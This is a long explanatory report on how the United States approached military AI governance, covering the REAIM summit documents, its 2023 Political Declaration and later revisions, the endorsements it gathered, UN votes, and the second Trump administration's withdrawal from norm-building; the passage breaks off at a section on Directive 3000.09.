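# The United States, the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI

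## The documents: three summit texts and one American declaration

In February 2023 the United States published a voluntary code of conduct for military artificial intelligence (AI), and for nearly two years its diplomats asked other governments to join. The US also endorsed the closing documents of two international summits on military AI, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Under the second Trump administration, work on the code stopped, and the US voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. In February 2026 it did not endorse the document of the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain.

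These texts belong to two separate tracks. The host governments of the summits drafted the three summit documents. The US government drafted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and announced it at the Hague summit. A government can join one track without joining the other. China, for example, endorsed the summit document in The Hague but did not join the American declaration. The tracks are easy to confuse because their dates and much of their vocabulary coincide.

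### REAIM and its three documents

REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The A Coruña document describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative", meaning that governments run it while companies, academics and civil society groups take part. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the Hague summit with South Korea as co-host, and some 2,000 delegates came, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). South Korea held the Seoul summit together with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The series depends on states volunteering to host. At the end of 2024, no state had yet committed to hosting a third summit, as Palayer and Bruun noted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

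A state that endorses one of the summit texts or the American declaration publicly supports it but takes on no legal duty. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the American declaration neither changes the existing legal obligations of the states that endorse it nor adds new ones. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration, so their commentary is the nearest thing to an official reading of it.

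The Call to Action from The Hague is the most general of the three. Its endorsers agreed that humans should "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI (quoted in Courthouse News), and they invited states to write national strategies and principles. Much of the rest concerns further discussion, including exchanges meant to let developing countries share in the benefits. In the Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, Lee called it "modest", which seems fair. The US and China endorsed it, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. The organisers had not invited Russia.

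In Seoul, governments adopted the Blueprint for Action, a list of 20 actions. It covers not only weapons but also cyber operations, electronic warfare and decision support systems (software that helps commanders plan or choose targets). It also includes a clause on keeping human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, the focus of AFP's headline, *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The US endorsed the Blueprint, while China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse it.

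The A Coruña document, Pathways to Action, is about putting the earlier principles into practice. Its recommendations include audit trails, incident reporting, risk assessments before deployment and a national focal point such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". For cooperation between states, it covers joint exercises, crisis-communication arrangements and the exchange of information on policies and legal reviews. It has no clause on nuclear weapons. Neither the US nor China endorsed it. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending. The document's recommendations on training, legal review and testing for defined uses closely resemble those in the declaration that American officials wrote three years earlier.

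### How the American text changed in 2023

The State Department released the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit. Most of it restated existing American policy. The Defense Department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO had followed with a similar set in 2021, and in January 2023 the Pentagon had updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), identifies one significant innovation, a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France had put this clause forward together for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

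Eight months after the launch, the State Department had not announced any endorsers besides the United States. American officials then negotiated a revised text with prospective partners. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November 2023.

The February text has twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full, and the November text has ten measures. The negotiators did not merge any. They deleted the nuclear clause, and they moved the practice on continued discussions into a list of commitments at the end, without its sentence on arms exports. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writes that the revision abandoned the commitment to further discussion, but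 it is there in the closing list. The other ten practices survived with changes of wording:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal compliance | "effective steps", so that forces use AI "only" in line with their legal obligations | "appropriate steps"; "only" is gone; new sentence on using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight | covers "all" high-consequence AI | "all" is gone; officials to oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
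| Principles | states to "adopt, publish, and implement" them | armed forces to "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Care by personnel | includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | phrase is gone |
| Bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
| Development records | "auditable" | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | capabilities and limitations of the system | adds the risk of automation bias |
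| Testing | monitoring process for systems that keep learning | monitoring becomes one example of a suitable process |
| Safeguards | ability to disengage or deactivate a system | this ability becomes one example of a suitable safeguard |

Only the measure on defined uses was unchanged. Depp regards every change except the loss of the nuclear clause as either an improvement or very minor. That is a little generous, since the revision also dropped the explicit reference to human judgment in the use of weapons and the plain requirement that a deployed system have an off switch. The closing commitments partly make up for the missing word "publish", as states promise there to make their support public and to release "appropriate information" on what they have done. Depp takes the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" as a sign that states should fix bias before it shows. It may mean less than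 that, since "deliberate" was the word in the Pentagon's own principles and "proactive" is the word in NATO's.

The most important change concerns the nuclear clause. According to Depp, many prospective signatories were reluctant to endorse limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. The objection did not come from states that wanted to automate their arsenals. American policy did not change, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the same commitment. Ten months later, about 60 governments accepted similar wording in the Seoul Blueprint.

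### What the ten measures require

The declaration covers "military AI capabilities", a deliberately wide term. Steene and Jenks include weapons in it, but also decision support, intelligence analysis, recruitment and payroll. The declaration would therefore cover a hypothetical target-recognition tool that scans drone video and marks what it classifies as enemy armoured vehicles, while an operator decides whether to fire. Such a tool is not usually considered an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets by itself.

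An endorsing state should first make sure its armed forces adopt the measures, and then take steps to keep its use of the tool within international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The text gives legal review, in which military lawyers examine the tool before its use, only as an example. Steene and Jenks mention law-of-war training and procedures for reporting violations as other possible steps, so a state could arguably satisfy this measure without a formal review, though other treaties may still require one. The state should also consider how AI might protect civilians, for instance by having the same software mark ambulances and schools.

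Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". A tool that picks out targets would presumably count, but the text does not define the term or specify which officials are senior. The American model is the review under Directive 3000.09, in which top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The oversight measure does not extend to use, so a senior official would approve the tool but would not have to approve any particular strike.

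The state should try to minimise unintended bias, such as a system repeatedly mistaking farm vehicles for armoured ones because its training footage came from another region. The word "unintended" is there because some bias is deliberate. Steene and Jenks cite promotion software that favours air-defence specialists because the army is short of them. Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" throughout, and the developers should keep records that defence staff can understand and audit. Steene and Jenks add that the measure gives nobody outside the defence establishment a right to see those records.

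The US Political Declaration says that operators, and the commanders who approve an AI tool's use, should have enough training to know where it fails and to make "context-informed judgments". They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. Of the declaration's measures, this one bears most directly on the human decision to fire. Each state decides how many hours of training are needed.

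Testing should match the tool's defined uses. If the army specifies the tool for spotting tanks in open country by daylight, its engineers should build it for that purpose and test it under those conditions throughout its life, not just before delivery. A commander could infer little from good results there about how the tool would perform in a city at night, so the army would need to define and test that use separately. If the software keeps learning from new footage, the army should check that critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks expect testing to be more rigorous where a failure could do more harm, but the text sets no maximum error rate.

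The last measure concerns failure in the field. If the tool began to mark buses as armoured vehicles, the army should be able to notice this and respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. The state could instead use another safeguard that it judged appropriate.

An army that applied the measures conscientiously would have a better tool and a better-trained operator. A less conscientious one could claim compliance with little effort, because each state decides for itself what is "appropriate", a word that appears in some form in six of the ten measures. No measure requires a human to approve each strike. The measures are all things states "should" do, but under the closing commitments endorsing states "will" implement them, keep talking to each other and promote the measures abroad. No outside body carries out inspections or collects reports.

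### Who endorsed the declaration

The revised text attracted endorsers quickly. Published totals differ by one or two, partly because some include the United States and some leave this unclear:

- 1 November 2023: 32 with the US. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) names 31 other states, although Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, put the number at 30 on the same day.
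- 13 November 2023: 46 with the US. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the press release for the formal launch, names 45 others.
- 22 November 2023: 47, the figure in Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Defense Department news story that leaves open whether the US is one of them.
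- 9 January 2024: 51 with the US, as Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, put it in remarks that appear in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024).
- 19 March 2024: 54 at the first plenary meeting, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary that does not specify whether the US is included.
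- End of December 2024: 58, which Palayer and Bruun took from the State Department's own page, again without specifying. This is the last known count from the department.

More than half of the endorsers are European, but the list also includes Japan, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia, Malawi and Libya. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, were not on the list on 1 November but had been added by the 13th. Britain, Singapore and Spain were also on it by then, so Kenya is the only REAIM host not on the list.

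China and Russia had not joined when Horowitz spoke in January 2024. Two months later Depp argued that Washington should first try to add Norway, a NATO ally, and the Philippines, where the US might hope to base autonomous systems. India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined either. Dropping the nuclear clause had made the declaration acceptable to many states without nuclear weapons, but its only supporters among the permanent members of the Security Council were still the three that had proposed the clause: the United States, Britain and France.

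## The case for leading through voluntary norms, 2023 to 2024

The Biden administration assumed that armed forces would adopt AI and saw good reasons for them to do so, so it was never likely to propose a halt. In May 2023 Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that AI could help commanders "avoid unintended engagements and minimize civilian casualties". She also thought it could help governments verify arms control agreements, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. According to a US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, leaders with better information might also avoid escalating a crisis by mistake.

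Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who launched the Political Declaration in The Hague, called the American approach "responsible speed". The governments that endorsed the Call to Action at REAIM (2023) similarly recognised that a state could fall behind militarily by adopting AI too late, and that it could cause "inadvertent harm" by adopting AI before doing enough research and testing.

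### Why a voluntary code, and why an American one

The case for shared norms also rested on the danger of other countries' mistakes. Stewart warned of systems that were badly designed or barely tested, and of users who did not understand their limits. American officials were reluctant to describe in public how such systems might fail, but Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* gives examples of the kind that worried them, such as software that marks a hospital as an army base or mistakes the launch of a research rocket for the start of a nuclear attack. A country that tested its own systems carefully, as the Pentagon could, would still be exposed to another army's errors, which is presumably why the administration called responsible use "a shared challenge".

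A treaty looked likely to take a long time. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which dates from 2016, decides by consensus, and by 2023 its members had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. A treaty on such weapons would also have left out much of what armies do with AI. The Pentagon's most ambitious AI project at the time, Joint All Domain Command and Control, was meant to combine sensor data, identify targets and select a weapon, which a human would then fire. It would fall outside most definitions of a weapon system. A voluntary code could cover it, along with logistics and intelligence software, and governments could start work on such a code at once.

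The voluntary norms could start at once because much of their text was already American policy. This made them easy for Washington to follow, which critics could fairly call convenient. But American officials could also explain from experience the practices they were asking others to adopt.

The declaration was supposed to carry more weight as more countries endorsed it. Jenkins explained this in autumn 2023, in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, using human control of nuclear weapons as an example. Even countries without nuclear weapons should adopt the principle, Jenkins argued, because each one that did so helped to "make it a real norm for all countries". But a strategy that depends on wide endorsement gives every hesitant government some influence over the content, and within about two months the US had dropped the nuclear clause because prospective signatories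 objected to it.

Officials were fairly modest about what they had achieved. In *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together*, a speech in New Zealand, Jenkins (2024) presented the declaration as a foundation for dialogue about what "responsible" use "really means". Steene and Jenks called it "only a first step". The case for voluntary norms therefore depended heavily on what the endorsing states would do next.

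### The Seoul summit, the Maryland plenary and the UN vote

The US endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and the Blueprint for Action in September 2024. Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint's text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), suited the American position. The endorsers agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and they acknowledged the Political Declaration as one of several initiatives that should complement each other.

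The Blueprint went further on human control than the revised declaration. Its endorsers called for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", ten months after the United States had cut its own wording on the subject. The endorsers also copied the nuclear clause from the first version of the declaration almost word for word, adding that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That addition probably helped, because it answers the objection that such a clause legitimises the weapons.

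The declaration's own follow-up process began at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries attended, some of them online. They came from 46 of the 54 endorsing states (counting the US) and from 14 observer countries, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the states that described how they were putting the principles into practice. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials that the department had made public the previous November.

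Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said after the meeting that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Stewart saw its particular value in letting governments discuss military AI with each other behind closed doors, whereas the REAIM summits also included activists and other outside groups. The endorsing states set up three working groups:

| Working group | Led by | Subjects |
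| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | training, documentation, appropriate care by personnel |
| Oversight | Austria | legal review, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

Together the groups covered nine of the declaration's ten measures, all except the general one on adopting the principles. The US chose the most technical subjects because, as Mortelmans put it, the Americans had a "comparative advantage" there. Shortly before the plenary, a State Department official had told Breaking Defense (2024) that different endorsing states would host a series of yearly conferences, and that smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames in between and report back. The second conference was due in 2025.

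It is unclear what the working groups produced. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published shortly before the A Coruña summit, mentions one plenary and the creation of the groups but describes no results. It says the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. The groups had about ten months between the plenary and the end of Biden's term, which is little time for officials from dozens of countries to agree on testing methods or training standards.

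The administration's last step in this direction was its vote for General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution. In effect, REAIM's two founders were trying to bring the subject of military AI to all UN members. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the text of the resolution, affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning. It encourages states to exchange views and help developing countries, and asks the Secretary-General for a report on opportunities and challenges, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

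The resolution prohibits nothing and does not open treaty negotiations. A government that wanted broad, non-binding talks, separate from the dispute over autonomous weapons, could easily support it. The US had also been careful about venues in March 2024, when it led a General Assembly resolution on civilian AI and deliberately left out military uses so that every state could agree. A senior official said at the time that there were "ample places" for the military discussion, including within the UN.

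### The objection from treaty advocates

A week after the Hague summit, 33 states in the Americas met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for such a treaty, welcomed their call and dismissed the American declaration as "feeble" and "a significant step backwards". One of the campaign's officials described the declaration as an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to get a treaty. The campaign argued that the declaration was weak and would also do damage, because governments could cite it as proof that they were already acting.

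Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American group that also wants binding rules, was milder. He thought the principles were "comprehensive and commendable" and a useful list of the issues that any system of control would have to address. But he said they were unenforceable, and that a state, "including the United States", could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity".

In March 2023, before a session of the expert group in Geneva, a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense in a written statement that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. Definitions of an autonomous weapon did vary widely. A broad one would include an old-fashioned landmine, which explodes without any human decision. China had proposed one so narrow that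 it covered only indiscriminate weapons that no human oversees and no one can switch off. Air defence systems such as the American Patriot, which can pick targets and fire automatically, fall between the two.

The spokesman argued that negotiations across such gaps were "likely to fail". The US wanted the group first to clarify how existing law restricts these weapons, using a proposal that the US and five allies had made in 2022. Supporters of a treaty could back this as an "intermediate step". The Defense Department added that the declaration was meant to complement that proposal, not replace it.

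One weakness in this reply is that the US cited disagreement among states as its reason to wait but was itself one of the states that disagreed. A clear majority in the expert group favoured a binding instrument, according to the journal note, but the consensus rule allowed a minority to prevent one. The group did not adopt the American alternative either, a set of draft articles that the US and six other countries put forward in May 2023 and had built largely from points the group had previously accepted. Treaty advocates concluded that they should negotiate without the consensus rule, as governments had done for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. A treaty negotiated without the consensus rule could probably go ahead without the major military powers, but it would then not bind the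 states with the most advanced systems.

American officials also feared, according to Breaking Defense, that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it. That fear alone is a weak argument for a voluntary code, since a government willing to break a treaty would readily ignore a declaration too. A better argument is that the code mostly covers things a competent army should want anyway, such as targeting tools that have been tested and operators who know when those tools fail. States may well keep promises of this kind without enforcement. They have less reason to keep a promise to give up a weapon that works, so the case for a treaty is much stronger for such weapons.

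There is less support for the claim that the declaration drew governments away from a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in 2018. In autumn 2023, Austria introduced a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and also joined the American declaration, whose oversight group it later led. At least one prominent supporter of a treaty evidently saw no need to choose between a treaty and the declaration. The Assembly's later resolutions on autonomous weapons were modest, and the 2024 resolution provided for only two days of consultations. But the deadlock in Geneva began before the declaration, and Just Security's account of these resolutions does not attribute their modesty to the American initiative.

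### China's choices at The Hague and Seoul

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. The official list (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States, though news reports rounded the total to 60. Endorsing it committed Beijing to little, since the Call to Action is very general and does not mention nuclear weapons. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, attended the summit and pointed to two papers on military AI that China had sent to the UN. He said the issue required "the united response of all countries" (Corder, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, Associated Press).

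The Chinese delegation took part in the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and about 30 other governments there were also counted as not endorsing it. The delegation's leader, Ma Shengkun, urged countries, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The article, published in a state-run newspaper, accused foreign media of having "hyped" China's refusal but did not explain it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also gave no explanation the next day, telling reporters that China would remain "open and constructive". The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), lists China's principles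 for AI, including a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, most of which would fit easily in the Blueprint.

Outside observers have offered two explanations. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. This is plausible because the clause was one of the clearest additions since the Hague summit. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a more general reason in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, saying that China joins international discussions but is wary of "specific commitments that might tie its hands".

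The two explanations are compatible. China probably did not object to the principle that a human should decide on a nuclear strike, since Xi Jinping agreed to that with Biden two months later. But the Blueprint's clause covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which could include the use of software that analyses intelligence or warns of an incoming attack. A government that wanted to avoid limits on its use of such software would have had reason to refuse the text.

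## The case for staying out, 2025 to 2026

Work on the Political Declaration stopped in 2025, when the second Trump administration took office. The second conference of endorsing states, due that year, apparently never took place, and no official seems to have explained why. The administration has not published a full argument against international norms for military AI. Its position appears in two short statements to the UN's First Committee in autumn 2025 and in an AI strategy that the Department of War released on 9 January 2026. Neither statement mentions the declaration or REAIM.

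### Sovereignty and innovation

On 27 October 2025, the American delegation gave its general view in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). It began by saying that AI would reduce unintentional harm in war by giving commanders a better picture of the situation, and that it would increase confidence in arms control agreements. Mallory Stewart, a Biden official, had made both points in Geneva in 2023. The delegation then departed from the Biden administration's position, calling efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive and saying that governance must respect national sovereignty. It offered to work with other countries on innovation "while resisting unnecessary restrictions".

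Ten days later the committee voted on draft L.46, the second resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea. The US had voted for the first, resolution 79/239, in 2024, but it voted against this one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The official tally was 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, 2025, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against. Every other NATO member voted in favour, and so did China.

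In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over AI and American "warfighters". It argued that a UN attempt to settle how AI develops would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and would slow innovation.

These are strong words for a resolution whose main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva. The resolution describes the meeting as "informal exchanges" in which states would share their views on a report by the Secretary-General. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would then write a factual summary. None of this would give the UN control over any country's armed forces.

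The argument is stronger as a prediction, because the American diplomats were right that informal talks would produce demands for something more permanent. The Secretary-General had already recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and Just Security thought the Geneva meeting would probably prepare the way for an open-ended working group, a UN forum that all members can join. At the meeting in June 2026, most states wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Many governments also want binding rules, starting with autonomous weapons.

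They also had a reason to worry about this forum. The General Assembly decides by majority, so a state that loses a vote by 163 to 5 can expect to block little there. A single state can block decisions in the UN Disarmament Commission, which requires consensus. The US did this in early 2026, when it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies for reasons similar to those it had given in the First Committee. Just Security reports that the commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

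Even so, a working group is far from "centralized control". It could recommend rules, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. A UN process could still create expectations that the US would find awkward to ignore. That is a real drawback for a government that wants freedom to act, but calling it a violation of sovereignty seems an exaggeration.

The administration did not apply the principle consistently, either. In the speech explaining its vote on L.46, the United States also joined the consensus on a UN resolution about cyber security and recognised "the significance of the Global Mechanism", a continuing UN forum on that subject. It attached conditions, including that the forum must not add "exorbitant" costs to the UN budget. Three days of talks on AI do not seem a greater threat to sovereignty than a continuing forum on cyber security. Perhaps the administration thought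 it could still prevent a UN process on AI, while the one on cyber security already existed.

The claim about innovation rests mainly on competition. Klare connects the vote with Trump's call for the US to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. Some supporters of REAIM recognise the same pressure. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from A Coruña, quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, describing governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". He said they want responsible limits but do not want to hold themselves back while Russia and China are "moving very fast". He concluded that work on responsible use had become more urgent. An American official could reasonably conclude the opposite, since the country with the most advanced technology has the most to lose from limits that its rivals might ignore. But the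 delegation did not name any system or practice that L.46 would slow down, and it is difficult to think of one.

### The "gold standard" and "any lawful use"

The administration also argued that the US did not need outside guidance. In its explanation of the vote, the United States called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI in all domains, including the military. As evidence, it said the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for military AI before any other armed forces did. The policy is Directive 3000.09, from 2012, and the principles date from Trump's first term.

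American officials had based much of the Political Declaration on these same two documents. The second Trump administration is therefore proud of the policies that the Biden administration wanted other countries to copy, but it has lost interest in persuading them to do so. A good record at home may well be a reason to ignore the UN's advice about American forces, but it does not reduce the danger from other countries' badly tested systems, which had worried Biden's officials.

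That the United States was first in 2012 and 2020 also proves little about its practice today, and the January 2026 strategy makes the claim harder to assess. The strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security. The department wants "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and it accepts "any lawful use" as the limit on the use of AI.

There is a serious case for that limit, although it has to be pieced together. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm, whether or not a weapon contains AI, and military lawyers have long experience interpreting it. An additional rule for AI would either repeat the law or forbid something the law allows, which an enemy might still do. On this view, "responsible AI" is a second, vaguer standard that slows the adoption of lawful systems without making them any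 more lawful.

But most of the Political Declaration deals with how an army makes its tools reliable, and a general reference to the law settles little of this. In the case of the hypothetical target-recognition tool described earlier, the law requires an army to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but it does not specify how engineers should test the software on buses and farm vehicles, or how much training an operator needs. An army that accepts "any lawful use" as its limit could still do this testing and training thoroughly, or it could do very little and discover the problem after a strike.

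Just Security calls the phrase "relatively unspecific" and considers it alongside other official statements. The administration's National Defense Strategy describes the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and Trump has denied needing international law. If the law is to be the only limit, it matters which law the administration means, though these remarks do not show that American forces have stopped following the law of war.

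### From New York to A Coruña and Geneva

The paragraph votes on L.46 show that the US objected to more than the Geneva meeting. The US, Israel, Iran and Russia had asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The committee voted separately on seven of the operative paragraphs, which contain a resolution's decisions and requests. The United Nations recorded the US voting for one and against six, including two on which it cast the only no vote.

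The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5. The same five states voted against it, and 5 abstained. On the same day the US opposed both Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons and a new text demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Britain and France also voted against the nuclear text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), so that vote is weaker evidence of a change in American policy.

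Shortly before the A Coruña summit, Just Security predicted that the US would not "pro-actively drive the discussions" as it had at the first two. On 5 February 2026 the US and China were among the 50 attending countries that did not endorse the Pathways to Action. The US administration does not appear to have given a reason, and Waldersee quotes no American official. Little else is public about what the American delegation did at the summit.

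A week later the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, with the US "strongly objecting", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the Geneva meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026 was the first on military AI under UN auspices, and that the US did not attend. Speakers still discussed the Maven Smart System, software that had helped US forces identify targets in Iran a few months earlier. Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge, but did not agree on any of them.

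Just Security regards the absence as consistent with the American explanation of the 2025 vote. That is probably right, but it is inferred from an earlier statement about a different decision. Russia had also voted against the resolution, yet it sent a delegation, submitted a working paper and argued that any further dialogue must proceed by consensus. China's delegation criticised the US for weak oversight of its AI companies, and no American was there to reply. Staying away did have one advantage for Washington, since any UN process without the US has a weaker claim to be universal.

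The Netherlands and South Korea brought a third resolution to the First Committee in autumn 2026. The committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 states in favour, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, a step beyond informal exchanges. The article gives only the number of votes in favour, so it is unclear how the United States voted, though another no would fit the administration's conduct over the previous year.

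### Possible reasons for the decision at A Coruña

The objection to UN control does not explain why the US declined to endorse the Pathways to Action, because REAIM is not part of the UN and its documents are not binding. In its explanation of the 2025 vote, the United States said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which the REAIM summit in A Coruña offered.

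The October statement was a little broader, because the United States also rejected control by "other global bodies". An official might stretch this phrase to cover a series of summits, although REAIM has no power to control anything. Washington may also have seen the summits and the UN talks as a single project, because the Netherlands and South Korea are behind both. Endorsing the summit document might then have looked like support for the UN process. This is speculation, and no official has said it.

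Shortly before the summit, Just Security offered the more general explanation that the administration is "not interested in international norm-building". This too is an inference, from the UN vote and the two defence strategies. The best evidence for it is that the administration stopped work on the Political Declaration, even though none of the objections in the two UN statements apply to that text. Americans wrote it, largely from policies that the administration still praises, and it gave the UN no role and set up no enforcement.

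The evidence is mixed. The offer of engagement outside the UN may have been sincere, and in July 2026 Just Security itself wrote that the US "has not rejected the REAIM process" in the way it has rejected a UN role. The American objection to the scientific panel is equally consistent with a narrow dislike of the UN and a wider rejection of norms, so it does not help decide between them.

Several delegates at A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the US and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of the relationship, had made "some countries" hesitant to sign joint agreements. They were not speaking specifically about the American decision, and their account may explain other governments' reluctance better than Washington's. Strained relations could also have made American officials less willing to support a text that mattered to European hosts, but the delegates did not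 say so. Britain, France, Germany and Canada endorsed the text despite the strain.

The wording may also have been a problem. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Pathways to Action went beyond the Political Declaration in places, such as incident reporting and sharing information about national oversight. A department that wanted "any lawful use" as its limit might well have disliked these additions. But it recommended that states share oversight information only "where consistent with national security", and several of its other recommendations resembled the declaration's. The document has no nuclear clause, so that cannot have been the obstacle.

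Of these explanations, a general lack of interest in international norms seems the most likely, because it accounts for both the end of work on the declaration and the decision at A Coruña. Dislike of particular wording may have contributed. Outside the UN, the administration has mostly just stopped taking part, so "rejection" could be too strong for the American attitude there.

### Whether the US has withdrawn

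The US does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Political Declaration, the Call to Action or the Blueprint for Action. Just Security described the declaration's process as "stopped" in February 2026 and "suspended" in July. Both words refer to the diplomatic work, not to a withdrawal of the US endorsement. Since an endorsement creates no legal duty, the administration could stop acting on it without announcing anything.

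The US therefore remains a formal endorser of the declaration, including its closing commitments. It has evidently stopped leading the discussions and promoting the text. It is harder to tell from outside whether the US still implements the measures at home.

Letting the texts lapse in this way makes it easier to return to them. A later administration could reconvene the working groups without first rejoining the declaration. The current administration will have another chance to engage outside the UN in April 2027, when Kenya is due to host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi.

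## Where the two positions part, and what the evidence shows

### Whether American practice has changed

Directive 3000.09, which both administrations have held up as a model, is the first place to look for a change at home. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include many guided missiles, attack only targets that an operator has selected.

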